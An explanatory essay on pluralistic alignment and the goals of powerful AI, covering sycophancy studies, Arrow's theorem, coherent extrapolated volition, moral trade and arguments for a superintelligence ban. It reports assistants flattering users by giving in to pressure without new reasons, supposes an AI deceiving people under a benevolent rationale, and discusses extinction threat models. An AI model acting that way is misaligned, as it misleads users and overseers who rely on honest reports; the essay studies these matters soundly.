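Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems around people's differing values instead of an average of them. It is broader than political neutrality because it also covers advice on private life. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three forms. To see how they differ, suppose a father asks an assistant whether he should try to stop his daughter from marrying a man of another religion.

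An Overton-pluralistic system shows him the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views a society considers acceptable. The system might tell him that many religious communities see marriage within the faith as a duty, that others leave the choice to the couple, that some parents who object at first later change their minds, and that an adult daughter has a legal right to decide. This treats the father as someone who can think for himself. But the developers have to choose which answers are reasonable, and a devout father will notice if they include only liberal ones.

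A steerable system adapts to the user or to a community. If the father has said that he is an observant Muslim, it answers as a thoughtful member of his community might, perhaps by explaining what Islamic law permits and how to talk to his daughter about it. It would tell a secular father that the choice is his daughter's. Both fathers get advice they can use, but the system has to avoid assuming that all Muslims think alike. The result also resembles Kukathas's islands, because each community hears its own view and the daughter has no say in which community she belongs to.

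A distributional system matches the spread of opinion in a population. If 65% of a country's people think that the father should try to stop the marriage, about 65 of every 100 fathers who ask will be told to try, and the rest will be told not to. This is useful to researchers simulating a survey, but it is an odd way to give advice, since the answer a father gets depends on luck. As with population averages, a minority of 3% will hardly ever hear its own view, even from an assistant that represents the country perfectly.

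The three designs rest on different assumptions about what people share. The first requires people to agree on which views are reasonable, but not on which is right. The second requires less agreement about values, as long as people accept that their neighbours' assistants will give different advice. The third requires no agreement on values, but people must agree on which population to count.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

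A system can pass the third test without showing anybody a view that differs from their own. Suppose 65 of the 100 fathers want to stop the marriage, 35 don't, and the assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers split 65 to 35, exactly like the population's opinions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this is roughly what happens now. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their responses, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The assistants learn to be sycophantic, or to tell users what they want to hear, and each conversation loses the disagreement that pluralism is supposed to respect.

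Their remedy is for the assistant to admit the limits of a view, point out when other reasonable views conflict with it, and change its position only for a reason. In one of their examples, a user plans to put all his emergency savings into a single cryptocurrency. The assistant warns him that he may need the money just when the price has fallen. He replies that it is being too cautious and should just confirm the plan. The assistant then says that the plan makes sense, even though he has given no new argument.

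The researchers wrote 198 short conversations of this kind, about health, money, politics, work, personal relationships and disputed facts. In each, the user made a claim and then insisted on it without adding evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of the 100 it was tested on. Trained coders judged that Claude had just given in about half the times it changed its position, and had a good reason 18% of the time.

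These figures need some caution. Both models have since been superseded. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't necessarily a fault. The user also never offered a new reason, so the assistant could change its mind on principle only if it thought of a reason itself. The researchers' overall score doesn't seem to fit their definition either. For each response under pressure, they multiply three numbers between 0 and 1. One of these is 1 if the assistant admits the limits of the view and 0 if it doesn't. Only 11.6% of Claude's responses under pressure did so, so its average score can't exceed 0.116, yet they report 0.21. The rates for the separate behaviours are probably more reliable.

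Vishwarupe and colleagues also ask who decides what counts as a good reason in their own work. A strict judge might accept only published evidence, whereas another would also accept personal experience or a community's traditions. If the assistant changes its advice to the father because he mentions a promise he made to his dying mother, some judges will think it has learned something important and others that it has given in to emotional pressure. Its developers can't settle this disagreement with facts. Both models stood firm most often on disputes that evidence could resolve, and gave way most readily on disputes about values, which concerned work and personal relationships.

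## Arguments about the goals of very powerful AI

Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued about what very powerful AI should aim at. They often call such a system superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. A father can ignore an assistant's advice about his daughter's marriage, but he could not ignore a system that ran his country's economy and changed the world faster than any parliament could respond.

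When governments agree on a declaration that settles very little, legislatures and courts work out the rest, and later generations can change it. An AI system that pursued its goals with enough power might leave people much less to work out or change. A consensus could therefore settle enough for a constitution but too little for the goals of a superintelligence.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

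In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Every leading theory either leaves many questions open or has implications that most people find hard to accept. Even if somebody found the true theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone else, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore considers three methods for finding principles that people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree about morality.

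The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, and he thinks human rights are the best candidate. He doesn't want to rely on each country's own idea of justice, partly because some countries' practices are oppressive and partly because AI, like the internet, may work much the same way everywhere.

The rights with the most support would give an AI system the least guidance. Nearly everyone accepts negative rights, such as the right not to be tortured, but these only rule things out. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give the system something to aim at, but they have less support. A system running an economy could respect every negative right and still have to choose between hospitals for the old and schools for the young. Prohibitions are often enough for a person, who has her own plans to pursue within them, but the system would need someone to give it goals.

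Gabriel's second method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. They might also want people to keep some control over AI, and might require it to benefit the world's worst-off. This last requirement goes well beyond what people actually agree on. Most Republicans in the Gallup and Kettering survey thought people should be responsible for meeting their own basic needs, and they may not care what they would have chosen behind the veil. A devout woman could also object that she would have to choose without the faith she uses to judge everything else.

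The third method is social choice, which means combining people's views by a fair rule. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet found a problem with the most obvious rule, majority voting. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three priorities for an AI system:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Health | Liberty | Tradition |
| Group 2 | Liberty | Tradition | Health |
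| Group 3 | Tradition | Health | Liberty |

If two thirds of people prefer health to liberty, two thirds prefer liberty to tradition, and two thirds prefer tradition to health, then whichever of the three an AI system puts first, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can always satisfy a few mild conditions, such as that no single person dictates the result.

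*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no coherent way to define the best interest of society. This goes too far, because Arrow showed only that no rule works for every possible set of rankings. Some rules work well if people's rankings are similar enough. Schwartz and Bardi found a common order of values in averages, which would help if individuals also shared it. The theorem also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one option to another.

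Gabriel also considers letting people debate and vote on an AI system's most basic rules, which would give those rules legitimacy. But he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same. Even a fair count of everyone's opinions would preserve any mistake most people make.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

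One proposal tries to correct such mistakes without letting a few people decide what they are. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the procedure, which runs roughly:

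1. The AI predicts what people would want under these better conditions.
2. It repeats the prediction for humanity as a whole.
3. It looks for the wishes on which people would converge.
4. It acts on those wishes, but not where people's wishes would diverge.

This is a thin consensus among idealized people. It might have helped in the Yoder case, where part of the dispute was about facts.

In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that where people disagree fundamentally, the AI could fall back on shared principles for handling disagreement. They would include every living human, because that is an obvious line that many people could agree on. Animals would count to the extent that people would care about them. The aim is to avoid a catastrophically bad result, and the AI need not solve every problem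 in human life.

The procedure could still be hard on identity groups. French-speaking Quebecers want their descendants to go on speaking French. If they had grown up farther together with English speakers, they might care less about this, but coming to care less may be exactly what they fear. Religion raises a similar problem. If there is no God, believers who knew more would lose their faith, and if there is one, atheists who knew more would lose their disbelief. The AI could then act on wishes that billions of people now reject. Each side might accept the procedure in advance because it expects to be proved right, but the losing side would have only the AI's word that it had been wrong.

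Nobody could easily check an AI's claim about what idealized people would approve of. *Position* (2026) points out that an AI would deceive us if it concluded that such people would approve of some benevolent deception. The paper proposes accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as a minimum that no prediction about people's wishes could override. *Positive Alignment* (2026) questions the idea of convergence and doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

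### Why reflection might drive people apart

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) has a detailed argument that people's values may not converge. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. Somewhat shortened, its argument runs:

1. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good.
2. They agree largely because these goods are useful for almost any purpose.
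3. Once people have plenty of these goods, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, and there they may disagree.
4. People today are also under pressure to conform, which hides or reduces their disagreements.
5. They have done very little moral reflection, so we don't know where more of it would lead them.
6. Advanced technology will let people pursue very specific goals and even change their own nature.
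7. So agreement today is weak evidence that people will agree later.

For example, a hedonist thinks only pleasure is good in itself, while her neighbour thinks what matters is getting what one wants. Both support hospitals, because illness is painful and interferes with people's plans. But if she had far more power, the hedonist might want to put everyone into a state of bliss in which they hardly want anything. Her neighbour might think this nearly worthless.

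The fourth step is less clear than the others. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, whose president announced in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, that God wanted the Church to give up polygamy. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, so they seem to sincerely hold a view that the Church first adopted under pressure. People may therefore keep agreeing as long as they have to deal with one another. The pressure to agree would be weaker if AI let each group produce everything it needs by itself.

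Forethought illustrates the fifth step by comparing reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If both take *n* one-metre steps in random directions, the typical (root mean square) distance between them is √(2*n*) metres, or about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

But suppose that before each step, both walkers move a tenth of the way back towards a common landmark. The typical distance between them then levels off at

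√(2 / (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 3.2 metres,

however long they walk. So whether people end up far apart depends less on how much they reflect than on whether anything draws them in the same direction, such as good arguments or common human needs.

The discussion experiments give some evidence of both patterns, since the two sides converged in Texas, where they met, and diverged in Colorado, where they didn't. Forethought expects many people to choose AI advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do. That would resemble Colorado more than Texas, though neither experiment is much evidence of what would happen after years of reflection with a superintelligence.

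Forethought thinks convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people would avoid learning them, or would learn them and not want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who both want as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on what counts as pleasure and which kinds of minds produce it best.

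The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values could produce a nearly worthless future. His standard example of an AI with worthless goals is one that turns everything into paperclips. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices, but a superintelligence would have many more options, and the best option under one set could be terrible under the other. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to differences between humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a future in which people repeat the same perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly everything of value.

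If small differences in values are that dangerous, nobody should trust anyone else with great power, or even trust themselves after a book changes their mind. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks many people would use such power far better than a paperclip maximizer would. But he observes that people have never had to agree on how one ruler should arrange the whole universe. They have lived together partly because nobody had that much power.

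Forethought's standard is also very high. A future meets it only by achieving most of the value that it could, so a future could fall short and still be much better than today's world. Disagreement matters most between people who always want more of what they value. A Hutterite colony that wants farmland, a church and to be left alone could have nearly everything it wants, whatever happens in other galaxies.

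### Trade between moral views

Since people can want different things without getting in each other's way, Forethought puts more hope in trade than in convergence. Suppose a country has to divide a valley and a desert between two groups. The first group's ancestors lie buried in the valley, so it values the valley at 10 and the desert at 1. The second wants to build a solar-powered city in the desert and values the two places the other way round. If half of a place is worth half as much to each group as the whole, the possible results include:

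| Division | Value to first group | Value to second group |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both places | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each gets the place it values more | 10 | 10 |
| The first group gets everything | 11 | 0 |

Each group gets 10 of a possible 11 by specializing, though neither has changed its values. The trade is also more stable than an equal split. Suppose the first group could try to seize both places and would get nothing if it failed. Ignoring losses from fighting, it would gain on average from breaking an equal split if its chance of winning were above 50%, but from breaking the trade only if that chance were above 10/11, or about 91%. The trade is still a modus vivendi, but a fairly large shift in power would not end it.

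In Forethought's own, larger-scale example, most people might be content with a good society in our galaxy, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the utilitarians took the other galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted. People can also trade changes in behaviour. Someone who cares mainly about litter could agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares mainly about recycling stopped littering.

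Trade works only under certain conditions:

- The groups must want different things, or want things that can go together, such as a society whose members are both happy and wise.
- Each group must control something that the other wants.
- Each must be able to trust the other to keep the bargain. Superintelligence might help by making contracts that nobody can break.
- The majority must not ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.
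- The groups must be able to trade before somebody makes the important decisions irreversible.
- Nobody should be able to profit from threats.

The first condition often fails in disputes between identity groups. If both groups had ancestors in the valley, both would value it at 10 and the desert at 1, and any division would leave them with a combined 11. Groups with similar values can therefore have less to gain from trade than groups with very different values. Forethought gives the example of two people who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Each might find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

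Sacred values are another obstacle. If a superintelligent negotiator offered the absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues studied a lot of money to compromise on such values, it might only make them angrier. It would do better to look for symbolic concessions, but it couldn't buy those the way it could buy land.

Threats could undo the benefits of trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Suppose people devote 99% of resources to good purposes and 1% to carrying out threats, but the same resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good. The harm would then outweigh the good by 100 to 99. Forethought says that it has not studied threats in depth and that there is little public research on them.

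Trade also doesn't help those who have nothing to offer, unless somebody else pays on their behalf. Chickens own nothing, and a girl whose community arranges her marriage may own nothing either. Growing wealth might make people more willing to pay for others, since those who have everything they want can afford to be generous. But Forethought calculates that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what their wealth could earn. If one group controlled the superintelligence, everyone else might also have nothing to offer in trade.

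The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, used to think that if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. He now puts the figure at 5% to 10%, partly because of the possibility of trade. These numbers are personal judgements, but they mean that even after taking trade into account, he expects people to miss most of what they could have.

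### Living together without a common goal

Some researchers think looking for one set of goals is a mistake. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until the intersection is "effectively empty". The values they still share, such as justice and welfare, are too general to give an AI system a definite objective.

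The first claim depends on requiring everyone to agree. Suppose 99.9% of people hold some preference. The chance that all members of a random group share it is about 37% for a group of 1,000 (0.999^1000) and about 0.005% for 10,000. As the group grows, the preference soon drops out of the intersection, even though almost everyone holds it. If we require agreement only among almost everyone, as this report mostly has, the intersection may contain a good deal.

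LaCroix's second claim is stronger, at least for goals. "Promote welfare" leaves nearly everything undecided. Prohibitions can be much more specific ("do not poison the water supply" is fairly clear), but as Gabriel found with human rights, they don't specify what a system should do instead. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter for institutions, which have to keep deciding whose interests a system serves and let the people it affects contest those decisions.

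In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that societies rest on shared objectives. They think people who disagree can live together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, learn what behaviour is appropriate in each setting, and express disapproval when somebody gets it wrong. A joke that is fine among friends may be out of place at work, and an AI system that helps to write comedy should likewise behave differently from one that answers customers' complaints. They suspect that trying to align everyone would often mean imposing one group's values on the others. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), they compare society to a quilt whose patches can differ as long as the stitching holds.

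This describes ordinary life better than a search for everyone's deepest wishes does, needs less agreement about values, and suits AI systems that work in many communities. But Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can stabilize bad behaviour. If an AI system learned what is appropriate from the Pueblo, it might help to enforce their membership rule. Someone would have to decide whether the women the rule penalizes count as a separate community with its own norms.

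Some decisions also affect every patch. One community can't have its own policy on whether a superintelligence changes the planet's climate. Decisions like this depend mostly on the stitching between patches, so Leibo and colleagues need something like Hampshire's fair hearing, along with enough power to enforce the result against whoever controls the AI.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith also considers which differences people need to tolerate. He imagines a sect of people who are kind, honest and law-abiding but want to spend all their money on paperclips. A liberal society would have no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors. If they slowly became the richest group without breaking any rules, they might turn most of the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider that a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs morally from killing people and taking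 what belongs to them. People may compete with a peaceful sect for unclaimed resources, but they may use force against murderers.

Given this distinction, a thin consensus that nobody may kill, rob or enslave anyone else could protect people who disagree about paperclips. But many disputes between identity groups involve what Carlsmith calls "meddling preferences", which are wishes about how other people should live. People who want religious law for a whole country, or want no woman anywhere to cover her face, would not be satisfied with a large territory of their own. A rule that everyone should mind their own business favours people who already want to. Carlsmith accepts that this kind of tolerance isn't neutral. He would also still forbid parents to abuse their children at home, so somebody has to decide what counts as abuse.

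Forethought's argument seems to weaken agreement on the minimum that *Position* proposes less than it weakens agreement on wealth. Extra money may matter little to people who already have plenty, but they still need to know whether a powerful system is telling them the truth. People could still disagree about particular cases. Some families keep a fatal diagnosis from a grandmother because they think it is kind, and they might want their AI doctor to do the same.

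### Agreement on avoiding catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares think that most of this debate is a distraction for now. Their argument in *Aligned to whom?* runs roughly:

1. Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any particular goals.
2. If anyone builds one under these conditions, it will kill everyone.
3. Most people don't want all life on Earth destroyed.
4. So countries can agree to ban superintelligence without agreeing on what it should aim at.

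They also fear that debating whose values a superintelligence should serve makes it look like a prize and encourages countries to race for it.

The third premise is about as safe as a claim about shared values can be, though they cite no survey for it. Even *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, which denies that humanity has a coherent common goal, makes an exception for humanity's survival. The agreement doesn't depend on coherent extrapolation, and people can want humanity to survive for different reasons. A believer may think that only God should end the world, while an atheist may want her grandchildren to live. A few people might dissent, such as those who care only about reducing suffering and think an empty universe would contain the least.

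Whether people would agree to a ban depends mostly on the first two premises, which are about facts and still disputed. Suppose two women both think human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen. One puts the risk from building superintelligence at 50%, and the other at one in a million. The first wants a ban, while the second may accept the risk because she hopes AI will cure her son's illness. They share a value, and may even rank it equally high, but they disagree about what it requires. With better evidence about the risk, they could agree without first settling any dispute about religion or the good life.

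A ban also needs more complete compliance than most laws. A country can tolerate a few thieves, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. Every government able to build one would therefore have to comply, or the others would have to stop it. Governments would have to agree on inspections and on how to respond to cheating, which is harder than agreeing that they want to survive.

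A long ban would also have drawbacks, and people might disagree about them. Someone with a fatal disease may have less to gain from waiting than a healthy twenty-year-old. If researchers learned to give a superintelligence chosen goals safely, avoiding extinction would no longer be a reason to keep the ban. Governments would then have to decide whose goals the superintelligence should have, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this question would be important.
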